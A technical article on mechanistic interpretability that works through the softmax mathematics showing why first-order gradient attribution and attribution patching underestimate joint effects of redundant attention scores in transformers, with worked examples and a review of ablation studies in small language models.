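# Why first-order gradient attribution misses the joint effects of perturbing several attention scores in transformers

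## Attention scores, gradients and joint perturbations

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each internal quantity of a neural network matters to the network's output. They all start from a derivative, and rate a quantity as important if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. In language models, researchers use them mainly for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour by the computations inside it. The methods are attractive because they take little compute, since one backward pass through the model rates every quantity at once.

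A partial derivative describes how the output changes as one attention score changes and the others stay fixed. In a transformer, the softmax couples these scores, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. Changing several at once can therefore alter the output far more, or far less, than the sum of the separate estimates.

### Inside one attention head

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. It updates these vectors layer by layer, using two kinds of component. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately, while attention heads carry information from one position to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced this design, with eight parallel heads in each attention layer.

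Take a single head and a single position that is to receive information. The head multiplies that position's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, $q$. With two more learned matrices it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position $j$ it can draw on. The rest is three lines of arithmetic:

$$a_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j s_j v_j$$

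The first line gives the attention score $a_j$, which measures how well the query matches the key. The second applies the softmax, which turns the row of scores into attention weights $s_j$. The third uses these weights to mix the values into the head's output $o$. The divisor contains $d_k$, the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small, a concern directly relevant to gradient attribution. They also kept positions from drawing on later ones by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero.

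An attention score can be any number, and changing one score leaves the others in its row unchanged. The attention weights in a row are positive and sum to one, so changing one weight must change at least one other. Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged.

The effect of deleting a position can depend heavily on how we delete it. Suppose the scores are 2, 2 and 0, and the values are the single numbers 1, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the output is 0.94. If we delete the first position by setting its weight to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged, the output falls by 0.47. If we instead set its score to minus infinity, the softmax shifts most of the freed weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output falls by only 0.06.

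Both interventions are useful, but queries and keys affect the output only through the scores. Any component that helps determine which positions a head attends to, rather than what it copies from them, therefore acts through the scores and is subject to this redistribution.

### Measuring an effect exactly

The standard causal test of a component is activation patching. An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while producing its output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a test with three runs. First, the model runs on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. Second, the model runs on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Third, the model runs on the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with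 its stored clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

To put a number on the result, researchers usually take the difference between two logits, the raw figures that the model assigns to candidate next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Write $z$ for whatever output measure they choose. The effect of component $i$ is then

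$$\Delta_i = z(\text{component } i \text{ patched}) - z(\text{nothing patched}).$$

The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would find components that deal with the language. The direction of patching also affects the result. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour, while noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break it.

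Activation patching measures the effect of an intervention directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* how many runs this would take for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts, and a reliable answer needs an average over many pairs.

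### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with one linear approximation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method in a write-up of a project begun at the AI company Anthropic. The argument is that a well-chosen patch is a small, local change, so a straight-line approximation to the model should predict its effect tolerably well. Let $u_i$ be the component's activation in the run under modification and $u_i'$ its value in the other run. The estimate is

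$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (u_i' - u_i) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial u_i},$$

the size of the change times the gradient, with the gradient taken at the unmodified run. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and Kramár and colleagues trace its use on neural networks back to papers from 2016 and 2017.

The saving comes from backpropagation, which gives the derivative of $z$ with respect to every activation in the model in a single backward pass. Two forward passes supply the $u_i$ and $u_i'$, and each estimate then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Nanda also conceded that the comparison is a little unfair, because it assumes the least efficient way of running activation patching.

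The method extends from components to the connections between them. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components read from that sum. So one can ask what happens if only component $j$ sees a changed version of component $i$'s output, while every other component sees the original. Nanda had sketched this variant, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a procedure, edge attribution patching. In the form that Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give it, the importance of the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

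$$I_{ij} = (u_i - \tilde{u}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j},$$

where $\tilde{u}_i$ is the sending component's output on the counterfactual prompt and $h_j$ is the input of the receiving component. Keeping the edges with the largest estimates yields a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour.

Nanda tested these estimates on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The estimates were close to the exact effects for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights of heads, but badly wrong for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where a patch changes a great deal at once. Syed and colleagues found that, averaged over three tasks, edge attribution patching recovered previously identified circuits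 better than a slower search based on activation patching. The method can therefore rank edges usefully, but its estimates of their effects can still be wrong. On the one task where they compared estimates with exact effects edge by edge, the match was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

Attribution patching spread because it is fast and its rankings are usable. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes it as a standard tool in automated circuit discovery and large-scale circuit tracing. Nanda himself was more cautious, and advised using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real interventions.

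### When two changes do not add up

Those checks usually involve more than one component. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which patches components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, which patches many together to see whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour. Researchers use gradient estimates in exploratory work but judge the resulting circuit by confirmatory patching, so they need to know how single effects relate to joint ones.

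Consider two attention scores, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and changes to them of size $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Holding the rest of the input fixed, treat the output as a function $z(a_1, a_2)$. The separate effects are

$$\Delta_1 = z(a_1+\delta_1, a_2) - z(a_1, a_2), \qquad \Delta_2 = z(a_1, a_2+\delta_2) - z(a_1, a_2),$$

and the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{12} = z(a_1+\delta_1, a_2+\delta_2) - z(a_1, a_2).$$

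The interaction is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained:

$$\mathrm{Int}_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2.$$

Redundancy produces one kind of interaction. Edin and colleagues illustrate it with a head that splits its attention equally between two positions with the same value. Removing one score leaves the output unchanged because its attention weight moves to the other position, but removing both changes the output completely. The head behaves like a logical OR gate, whose output stays on as long as either input is on. For an example with finite scores, suppose the scores are 5, 5 and 0, the values are 1, 1 and 0, and $z$ is the head's output. We can lower the first score to −5, the second score to −5, or both.

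Dependence produces the opposite kind of interaction. Suppose a head in one layer retrieves information that a head in a later layer needs. This is an AND gate, which we can model crudely by letting $z$ be the product of two attention weights, one from each head, where each head chooses between two positions with scores 5 and 0. If we again lower the 5 to −5 in either head, $z$ falls almost to zero, and doing the same in the other head then lowers it very little further.

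| | Each score alone | Sum of the two | Joint effect | Interaction | First-order estimate of the joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (OR-like) | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.983 | −0.977 | −0.033 |
| Dependent (AND-like) | −0.980 | −1.960 | −0.987 | +0.973 | −0.132 |

The joint effect is well over a hundred times the sum of the separate effects in the redundant case, and about half the sum in the dependent case. The first-order estimates of both joint effects are badly wrong. In the redundant case, the estimate for each score is −0.017, which overstates the effect of perturbing that score alone, but the two estimates add up to only about a thirtieth of the joint effect.

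Whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects also depends on the direction of the experiment. When both scores in the redundant head start at −5, raising either one alone to 5 restores 0.980 of output. Raising both restores 0.983, about half the sum of 1.960. The interaction is still −0.977, but it now offsets part of the separate effects instead of adding to them. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with gates. Noising one input of an OR circuit has no effect, whereas denoising one input does, and the pattern reverses for an AND circuit. A statement that joint effects are "larger" is therefore incomplete without the direction of the patch. Below, OR-like and AND-like refer to removal unless the context indicates otherwise.

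Both patterns also occur outside toy arithmetic. In GPT-2 Small, removing one of the heads that copy the correct name in indirect object identification causes backup heads to copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, but note that the backup heads usually compensate only partly, and cite a measurement in which they restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

Zhang and Nanda compared joint effects with sums of individual effects, though for MLP layers and not for attention scores. In GPT-2 XL, on factual prompts, they restored clean activations in windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent layers, and summed the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sums, respectively. These ratios measure effects on the probability of the right answer, which is a nonlinear function of the logits, so some of the excess may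 come from the choice of measure. But across their other combinations of measure and corruption method, the joint peak was still typically at least 20% higher.

A first-order estimate cannot register any of this, however accurate the gradient. Applied to both changes at once, it gives

$$\hat{\Delta}_{12} = \delta_1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_1} + \delta_2 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_2} = \hat{\Delta}_1 + \hat{\Delta}_2.$$

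The first-order estimate of a joint change is the sum of the estimates for the individual changes, so it implies zero interaction for every model and prompt. Nanda acknowledged this from the start, writing that the method "will neglect any interaction terms". This additivity needs careful interpretation when components are in different layers, because the gradient for an earlier head already includes effects that pass through later heads. Scores in the same row do not have this problem because none of them feeds into another.

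Two different errors are at work here, and it helps to keep them apart. The next terms of the Taylor expansion are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1^2 \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_1^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_2^2 \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_2^2} + \delta_1\delta_2 \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_1 \partial a_2}.$$

The first two terms describe how the output curves as each score changes alone, and a better estimate of each separate effect would account for them. The third term is zero unless both scores change, so patching one score at a time cannot reveal it. Zhang and Wang, who propose a correction to the separate effects, note that joint patches introduce these cross terms and that the number of computations needed to measure all of them grows with the square of the number of components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) likewise warn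 that, with their own method, getting every isolated effect nearly right does not guarantee a circuit that behaves as predicted when someone intervenes on all of it together.

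## What the mathematics of softmax shows

For scores in one row of one attention head, we can work out the cross term of the Taylor expansion exactly. The formulas show why two redundant positions both have tiny gradients, and why second derivatives recover only part of what the gradients miss.

### The gradient of a score

A score affects the output only through the attention weights. We therefore need the derivative of the output with respect to each weight and the derivative of each weight with respect to the score. The first of these is the value gradient. Since the head's output is $o = \sum_k s_k v_k$,

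$$g_k = \frac{\partial z}{\partial s_k} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial o} \cdot v_k .$$

The value gradient $g_k$ measures how fast $z$ would rise if position $k$ received more attention and no other position received less. Until the end of the section, we treat the value gradients as constants, which assumes that everything after the head responds linearly. Then $z$ equals $\sum_k g_k s_k$ plus a constant, so any non-additive effect must come from the softmax.

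Raising $a_j$ increases the numerator of $s_j$ and the denominator of every weight in the row. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -s_j s_k \quad (k \neq j).$$

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024), a study of the second derivatives of attention layers, writes the same result as a matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(s) - s s^\top$. The chain rule now gives the score gradient:

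$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = g_j s_j(1-s_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k s_j s_k = s_j\,(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k s_k g_k .$$

A position's score gradient is its attention weight times the amount by which its value gradient exceeds the attention-weighted average of all the value gradients. A position can therefore receive half of the attention and have a large value gradient, but still have a score gradient near zero if the average is about as large.

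Two papers on how transformers learn, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) and *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025), derive the same rule. Both call the difference from the average an advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better one option is than the current mix of options. This is a sensible training signal, since moving attention between two equally useful positions gains nothing. But it causes problems in attribution, because two positions that together supply everything useful have almost no advantage over an average that consists mostly of those same two positions.

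The weights sum to one, so we can replace $g_j$ by $\sum_k s_k g_j$ and collect terms. This yields the pairwise form in Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, a paper named after the correction it proposes, Gradient Interaction Modifications:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = \sum_{k \neq j} s_j s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Each pair of positions in a row contributes equal and opposite amounts to the gradients of their two scores. The score gradients in a row therefore sum to zero, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) also notes. This also follows from the fact that adding the same constant to every score in the row does not change the attention weights.

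A head with three positions might have weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and value gradients of 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions are redundant, and the small weight on the third keeps the score gradients from being exactly zero. The average $\bar g$ is 0.99. The score gradients are $0.495 \times 0.01 = 0.00495$ for each of the first two positions and $0.01 \times (-0.99) = -0.0099$ for the third. Ranking the scores by gradient size would put the third first, although its position receives 1% of the attention and contributes nothing to the output.

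### Why redundant positions have gradients near zero

Proposition 3.1 in *GIM* generalizes this pattern. Let $I_\epsilon = \{k : s_k > \epsilon\}$ be the set of positions whose attention weights exceed a small threshold $\epsilon$. If the value gradients in this set are all approximately equal to some constant $c$, then $\partial z / \partial a_j \approx 0$ for every position $j$ in the set.

To prove it, take a position $j$ in $I_\epsilon$ and split the pairwise sum:

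$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \in I_\epsilon} s_k (g_j - g_k) \; + \; s_j \sum_{k \notin I_\epsilon} s_k (g_j - g_k).$$

Every difference in the first sum is approximately zero, by assumption. The differences in the second sum may be large, but each is multiplied by a weight below the threshold. Edin and colleagues treat the significant weights as summing to approximately one, which makes the second sum negligible, and the result follows.

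It is worth keeping the terms that this argument drops, because they show when the approximation is good. Let $D$ be the largest difference between two value gradients inside $I_\epsilon$, let $r$ be the total weight outside it, and let $M$ be the largest difference between $g_j$ and a value gradient outside it. Then

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right| \le s_j\,(D + rM).$$

In the three-position example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the significant set contains only the first two positions, since the third weight does not exceed the threshold. So $D = 0$, $r = 0.01$ and $M = 1$. The bound is then 0.00495, which equals the gradient we found.

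The threshold $\epsilon$ only determines which positions must have equal value gradients for the proposition to apply; the gradient does not depend on it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the third position would join the significant set, the value gradients in the set would no longer be equal, and the proposition would not apply, even though the head and its tiny gradients are unchanged. A large $\epsilon$ makes the condition easier to meet, but more of the attention may lie outside the set.

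A small threshold does not guarantee a small $r$, because $\epsilon$ limits each neglected weight, not their total. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.05 and a value gradient of 1, while a thousand others share the remaining 0.9 equally and have value gradients of 0. Each of the thousand has a weight of 0.0009, well under the 0.01 that Edin and colleagues use to find cases in real models. Although the two significant positions agree perfectly, each has a score gradient of $0.05 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.045$, nine-tenths of what it would be with no cancellation. The proposition requires attention to be concentrated on the agreeing positions, a condition that can fail more easily in long prompts. How often real heads come close enough to meeting it is an empirical question, though Edin and colleagues found such rows in every input they examined.

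The proposition also covers a head with a single significant position, where the agreement is trivial. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 and the value gradients are 1 and 0, the gradient with respect to the larger score is 0.0099. It is small because the softmax is flat when nearly all the attention is on one position. This head has no redundancy, so a gradient near zero does not prove that a second position could take over.

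### The example with a large perturbation

We lower scores in the three-position head by 6 and compute the result exactly. The softmax depends only on the ratios of the exponentials, which start at 49.5 : 49.5 : 1. Lowering a score by 6 multiplies its exponential by $e^{-6}$, about 0.0025.

If we lower the first score alone, the ratios become roughly 0.12 : 49.5 : 1. The second position then receives almost all the attention, and the output falls from 0.99 to 0.9802, a drop of 0.0098. If we lower both scores, the ratios become 0.12 : 0.12 : 1. The third position then receives most of the attention, and the output falls to 0.197, a drop of 0.793. The joint effect is about 41 times the sum of the two separate effects.

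Each of the first two scores has a gradient of 0.00495, so the first-order estimate is a drop of 0.030 for one score and 0.059 for both.

| | One score lowered by 6 | Sum of the two separate effects | Both scores lowered by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.0098 | −0.0195 | −0.793 |
| First-order estimate | −0.0297 | −0.0594 | −0.059 |
| Second-order estimate | −0.0288 | −0.0576 | −0.234 |

Edin and colleagues conclude from their proposition that gradients underestimate the importance of scores in this situation. This is true of the joint effect, which the gradient underestimates by a factor of 13 in the example. But the gradient again overestimates the effect of lowering one score alone, here by a factor of three. The output stays between 0.980 and 1 however far we raise or lower the first score.

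The joint estimate omits the cross term and also contains errors in the estimates of the separate effects. Using the exact value of each separate effect leaves only the error from the missing cross term. The sum is then 0.0195, which is further from the true joint effect of 0.793 than the gradient-based estimate of 0.059, so more accurate estimates of the separate effects can make the joint estimate less accurate.

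The other fault is that a gradient describes the output only near the current scores, and a change of 6 goes far beyond that. Lowering the first two scores by 6 produces exactly the same attention weights as raising the third by 6, because the two resulting sets of scores differ only by a constant added to every score. Raising the third changes only one score, so interaction between scores cannot explain the error, yet the first-order estimate is still 0.059 and the true drop is 0.793. Kramár and colleagues describe this failure for single components. When only one key varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) of the query–key product, and a straight line fits it badly if the change starts or ends on one of the flat parts.

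The split between interaction and local error depends on which scores we regard as having changed. A patch that alters the keys of the first two positions can have the same effect as one that alters the key of the third, but we would attribute the shortfall to an interaction only in the first case. The size of the change does not depend on the description, and neither interaction nor local error matters much when the change is small. If we lower both scores by 0.1 instead of 6, the output falls by 0.00104 and the first-order estimate is 0.00099.

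### Second derivatives shrink as well

The natural remedy is to add the next terms of the Taylor expansion, including the cross term. To find it, we differentiate the score gradient $s_j(g_j - \bar g)$ with respect to another score $a_k$. Both factors change. The weight $s_j$ changes at the rate $-s_j s_k$. The average $\bar g$ is itself the output up to a constant, so it changes at the rate $s_k(g_k - \bar g)$. The product rule gives

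$$\frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_j \partial a_k} = -s_j s_k (g_j - \bar g) - s_j s_k (g_k - \bar g) = -s_j s_k\,(g_j + g_k - 2\bar g).$$

By the same steps, the second derivative with respect to a single score is $s_j(1-2s_j)(g_j - \bar g)$. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* gives an exact formula for the second derivatives of every attention weight in a row. Multiplying these by the value gradients and summing gives the same cross derivative.

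Now suppose again that the significant positions have the same value gradient $c$. For two of them,

$$g_j + g_k - 2\bar g = 2\sum_{l \notin I_\epsilon} s_l\,(c - g_l),$$

which is at most $2rM$ in size. The cross derivative is therefore no larger than $2 s_j s_k r M$. It contains the same factor $r$, the weight left over for other positions, that made the gradients small. As redundancy approaches perfection, the quantity that was meant to reveal the interaction disappears along with the gradients.

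In the three-position head, the cross derivative reduces to $-2 s_1 s_2 s_3$, which is −0.0049. When both scores are lowered by 6, the cross term adds 0.176 to the first-order drop of 0.059. The curvature of each score on its own reduces the estimated drop by only about 0.002, because $1 - 2s_j$ is only 0.01. The total is 0.234, or 30% of the true drop, which is better than the first-order estimate's 7% but still far too low.

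With stronger redundancy, the second-order estimate can be much worse. If the third weight is 0.0001 and the first two share the rest, lowering both of their scores by 12 reduces the output by 0.942, while the second-order estimate is 0.0084, less than 1% of that. Making the third weight a hundred times smaller cuts the derivatives about a hundredfold, but lowering each of the first two scores by an extra 4.6 is enough to cancel its effect on the output.

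What matters is how the cross derivative behaves over the whole change. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, writes the interaction between edits to two layers exactly, as a double integral of a mixed second derivative. The same calculus applies to two scores in one row:

$$\mathrm{Int}_{12} = \int_0^{\delta_1}\!\!\int_0^{\delta_2} \frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_1 \partial a_2}(a_1+u,\; a_2+v)\; dv\, du .$$

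A second-order estimate replaces the integrand by its value at the starting corner. In the example that value is −0.0049, but the average over the square is −0.0215, more than four times as large. The integrand is largest in magnitude, at 0.074, when both scores have fallen by 3.9 and all three positions have equal weight. Derivatives at the start give little information about the region where the interaction builds up. This is why Zhang and Wang, whose correction uses Hessian-vector products to get second-order terms, divide large patches into several steps and recompute the derivatives at each one.

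Adding third and fourth derivatives at the starting point does not make a Taylor expansion accurate beyond the range where it converges. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) studies how large a training step can be before a Taylor series for the loss stops converging. The loss contains the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is never zero for real scores but is zero at certain complex ones. The distance to the nearest of these zeros determines how large the step can be. For two options whose scores differ by $\delta$, the limit is $\sqrt{\delta^2 + \pi^2}$ divided by the rate at which the step changes that difference.

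Attention weights have the same denominator, so the same limit applies. When we lower the first two scores together, they act as a single option with odds of 99 to 1 against the third, so $\delta = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$. The series then converges only for changes smaller than about 5.57, and we lower the scores by 6. Truncating the series after orders one through five gives drops of 0.059, 0.234, 0.569, 1.031 and 1.489. The true drop is 0.793, and no drop can exceed 0.99 because the output cannot go below zero. If we lower only the first score, the limit falls to about 3.14.

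A zero second derivative does not rule out an interaction either. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) mentions that the second derivatives of a softmax over two options are all zero when the scores are equal. If the two positions have value gradients of 1 and 0, lowering the first score by 6 reduces the output from 0.5 to 0.0025, and so does raising the second by 6. Doing both reduces it only slightly further, to 0.000006. The separate drops add up to nearly twice the joint drop, an AND-like interaction of 0.495, yet the second-order correction at the starting point is zero.

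Testing pairs of scores can also miss the joint effect. If three equally useful positions share the 0.99 of attention, lowering one score by 6 reduces the output by 0.005, lowering two by 6 each reduces it by 0.019, and lowering all three reduces it by 0.793. An experimenter who tested every pair would find only small joint effects and could easily conclude that none of the three scores mattered.

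### Deleting weights instead of scores

Suppose we intervene on the attention weights and leave the remaining ones as they are. With fixed value gradients, $z$ is a linear function of the weights. Setting $s_j$ to zero changes it by $-s_j g_j$, and setting both $s_j$ and $s_k$ to zero changes it by

$$-s_j g_j - s_k g_k .$$

The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, and first-order estimates are exact for changes of any size, because the function is linear.

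In the three-position head, the choice of target matters enormously for one position and not at all for the pair:

| Intervention | First position | Second position | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight set to zero, others unchanged | −0.495 | −0.495 | −0.990 | 0 |
| Score set to minus infinity | −0.0098 | −0.0098 | −0.990 | −0.970 |
| Score lowered by 6 | −0.0098 | −0.0098 | −0.793 | −0.773 |

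If we set a weight to zero and then rescale the others so that they sum to one, we get the same weights as when we set the score to minus infinity. The rescaling is the only difference between the first two rows of the table, and it turns an interaction of zero into one of −0.970. With fixed value gradients, the interaction therefore comes entirely from the softmax normalisation. (The second row has no usable first-order estimate, because a non-zero gradient times an infinite change is infinite.)

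For some purposes, we can avoid this difficulty by attributing to the attention weights instead of the scores. The first position's weight gets an attribution of 0.495, which fairly describes what the position contributes to this output. First-order attribution handles changes to the value vectors just as well, because the head's output is also linear in the values when the weights are fixed.

But no change to a query or a key can produce the weights 0, 0.495 and 0.01, which sum to only 0.505. The attribution of any component that acts through queries or keys therefore inherits the small score gradients. Edin and colleagues stress that the gradients underestimate every component that contributes to those scores, including components many layers earlier.

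### When the value gradients change

In real models, the computation after the head is nonlinear because later layers contain more softmaxes, MLPs, and normalisation steps that rescale each position's vector to a standard size. So $\partial z/\partial o$ changes as the head's output changes, and the value gradients change with it.

The formula for the score gradient survives, because a first derivative involves only the current value gradients. Proposition 3.1 therefore still holds. The cross derivative acquires a second term. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $z$ with respect to the head's output $o$, then

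$$\frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial a_j \partial a_k} = -s_j s_k\,(g_j + g_k - 2\bar g) + s_j s_k\,(v_j - o)^\top H\,(v_k - o).$$

The added term describes the curvature of the rest of the model's response to changes in the head's output. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* similarly divides the curvature for a whole attention block into a part carried back from later computations and a part that arises inside the block.

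If the significant positions have nearly identical value vectors, $v_j - o$ is small for each of them and the added term is negligible. But the proposition requires only equal value gradients, a weaker condition. Two quite different vectors can have the same value gradient if they differ in a direction to which the output is locally insensitive.

For example, let the three value vectors be (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), with the same attention weights as before. Let the rest of the model compute $z = x + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$ from the head's output $(x, y)$. Initially $y$ is zero because the first two positions cancel, so the value gradients are again 1, 1 and 0, and the score gradients are the same as in the original example. Lowering both scores by 6 still reduces the output by 0.793.

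But lowering the first score alone now breaks the cancellation and raises the output by 0.466. The first-order estimate is a fall of 0.030. A second-order estimate has the right sign, but its predicted rise of 4.4 is more than nine times the actual one. The two positions satisfy the condition of Proposition 3.1 exactly, yet they are not interchangeable. The effects of deleting attention weights are also no longer additive. Setting either weight to zero by itself lowers the output by 0.372, while setting both to zero lowers it by 0.990.

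In trained models, the downstream response can be much larger than the local one. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function with the curvature of the full network's output as that neuron's input changes. Across three model families, the full-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. We can't apply this ratio to attention scores because the comparison concerns neurons, but it is a reason not to assume that the softmax term in the formula above is always the main one.

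Bounding the downstream term is difficult. Khemais derived a limit on how strongly one attention head's output can respond to a change in a single key or value, and it held at all twelve places tested in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But bounding an interaction between distant layers would require chaining such limits through every layer in between. Khemais did not do this, and expects the bound would be loose.

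There is also an interaction that arises before the softmax. A change in an earlier layer can alter both a query and a key, by $\Delta q$ and $\Delta k_j$. The score then changes by

$$\Delta a_j = \frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j + q \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The last product is zero unless both the query and the key change, so estimating their effects separately misses it. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis* points out that this contribution can remain even where the second derivatives of the softmax vanish. A correction for the softmax alone therefore does not account for it.

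## Ablating scores separately and together in language models

By Proposition 3.1, score gradients nearly vanish when the positions that receive most of a head's attention have similar value gradients. Edin and colleagues searched several language models for heads that meet this condition. Ablating part of a model means removing it or replacing it with something uninformative. They ablated the two largest attention scores, first separately and then together, and compared the effects.

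### How the search works

The search goes through a model one attention row at a time, with one row for each head and receiving position. One forward and one backward pass give every attention weight $s_j$ and value gradient $g_j$.

Edin and colleagues first discard rows that hardly affect the prediction. They rate each weight by $g_j s_j$, the first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if we deleted only that weight. They keep a row only if at least one of its weights ranks in the top 1% by this estimate. The row must also have at least two weights above 0.01, since redundancy needs at least two positions.

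The last condition is that the value gradients of those positions nearly agree, which Edin and colleagues define as a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.1. Value gradients of 1.0 and 1.1 would pass, while 1.0 and 1.5 would fail. They classify a row that meets all these conditions as attention self-repair, in which the softmax moves weight from a suppressed position to others with similar content, so the output barely changes.

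Every input examined contained such rows. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. In these rows, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

The appendix extends the comparison to five models: Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B. The results were similar. Edin and colleagues also ablated three scores at once, including in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. Ablating three scores can reveal redundancy that tests on pairs miss.

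### Why the joint effect comes out larger

In the 2025 version of the paper, Edin and colleagues did not rerun the model after each ablation. They recomputed the attention weights, multiplied them by the original value gradients, and took the change in the sum $\sum_k g_k s_k$ as the effect. With this measure, we can work out the result by hand. If we remove position $j$ from the row, the softmax divides every other weight by $1 - s_j$. The effects of removing one position, and of removing two, are then

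$$\Delta_j = -\frac{s_j(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - s_j}, \qquad \Delta_{12} = -\frac{s_1(g_1 - \bar g) + s_2(g_2 - \bar g)}{1 - s_1 - s_2}.$$

The numerator of the joint effect is the sum of the numerators of the separate effects, but its denominator is smaller than either separate denominator. So if $g_1$ and $g_2$ lie on the same side of the average $\bar g$, the joint effect is larger in magnitude than the sum of the separate effects, for any model and input. The same inequality holds if we lower both scores instead of removing them.

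When two positions have value gradients on the same side of the average, it follows algebraically that their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, so measuring this in a language model adds no further evidence. Edin and colleagues' empirical finding is that trained models contain many rows that meet their conditions. The size of the gap must also be measured, because it depends on how the model distributes its attention.

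It can vary enormously. Suppose the two largest positions have equal weights and equal value gradients. The joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects is then $(1-s)/(1-2s)$, where $s$ is the weight on each:

| Weight on each of the two positions | Weight on all other positions | Joint effect divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
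| 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 0.495 | 0.01 | 50.5 |

All five rows could satisfy the search conditions, since a weight of 0.02 is above the threshold of 0.01. In the first row, the sum of the separate effects would almost exactly equal the joint effect. The number of qualifying rows is therefore a measure of how often the value gradients agree, and a much weaker measure of how often the interaction is large.

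Fixed value gradients also leave out any nonlinear response in later layers. The resulting error is likely to be largest for the joint ablation, because removing both redundant positions changes the head's output far more than removing one. Later layers might compensate for part of the loss, making the true joint effect smaller than the calculated one, or they might depend nonlinearly on the missing information and amplify the loss. Determining which happens requires a full forward pass with the altered scores.

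### What the counts can and cannot tell us

Even with a perfect measure of the effects, the selection of rows would be a problem. Edin and colleagues choose rows that meet the condition under which their proposition predicts cancellation, and then find cancellation in them. This is a reasonable way to show that the mechanism operates in trained models, but we can't use it to judge how wrong a gradient estimate is for a typical attention score, because the plots exclude rows where the value gradients disagree.

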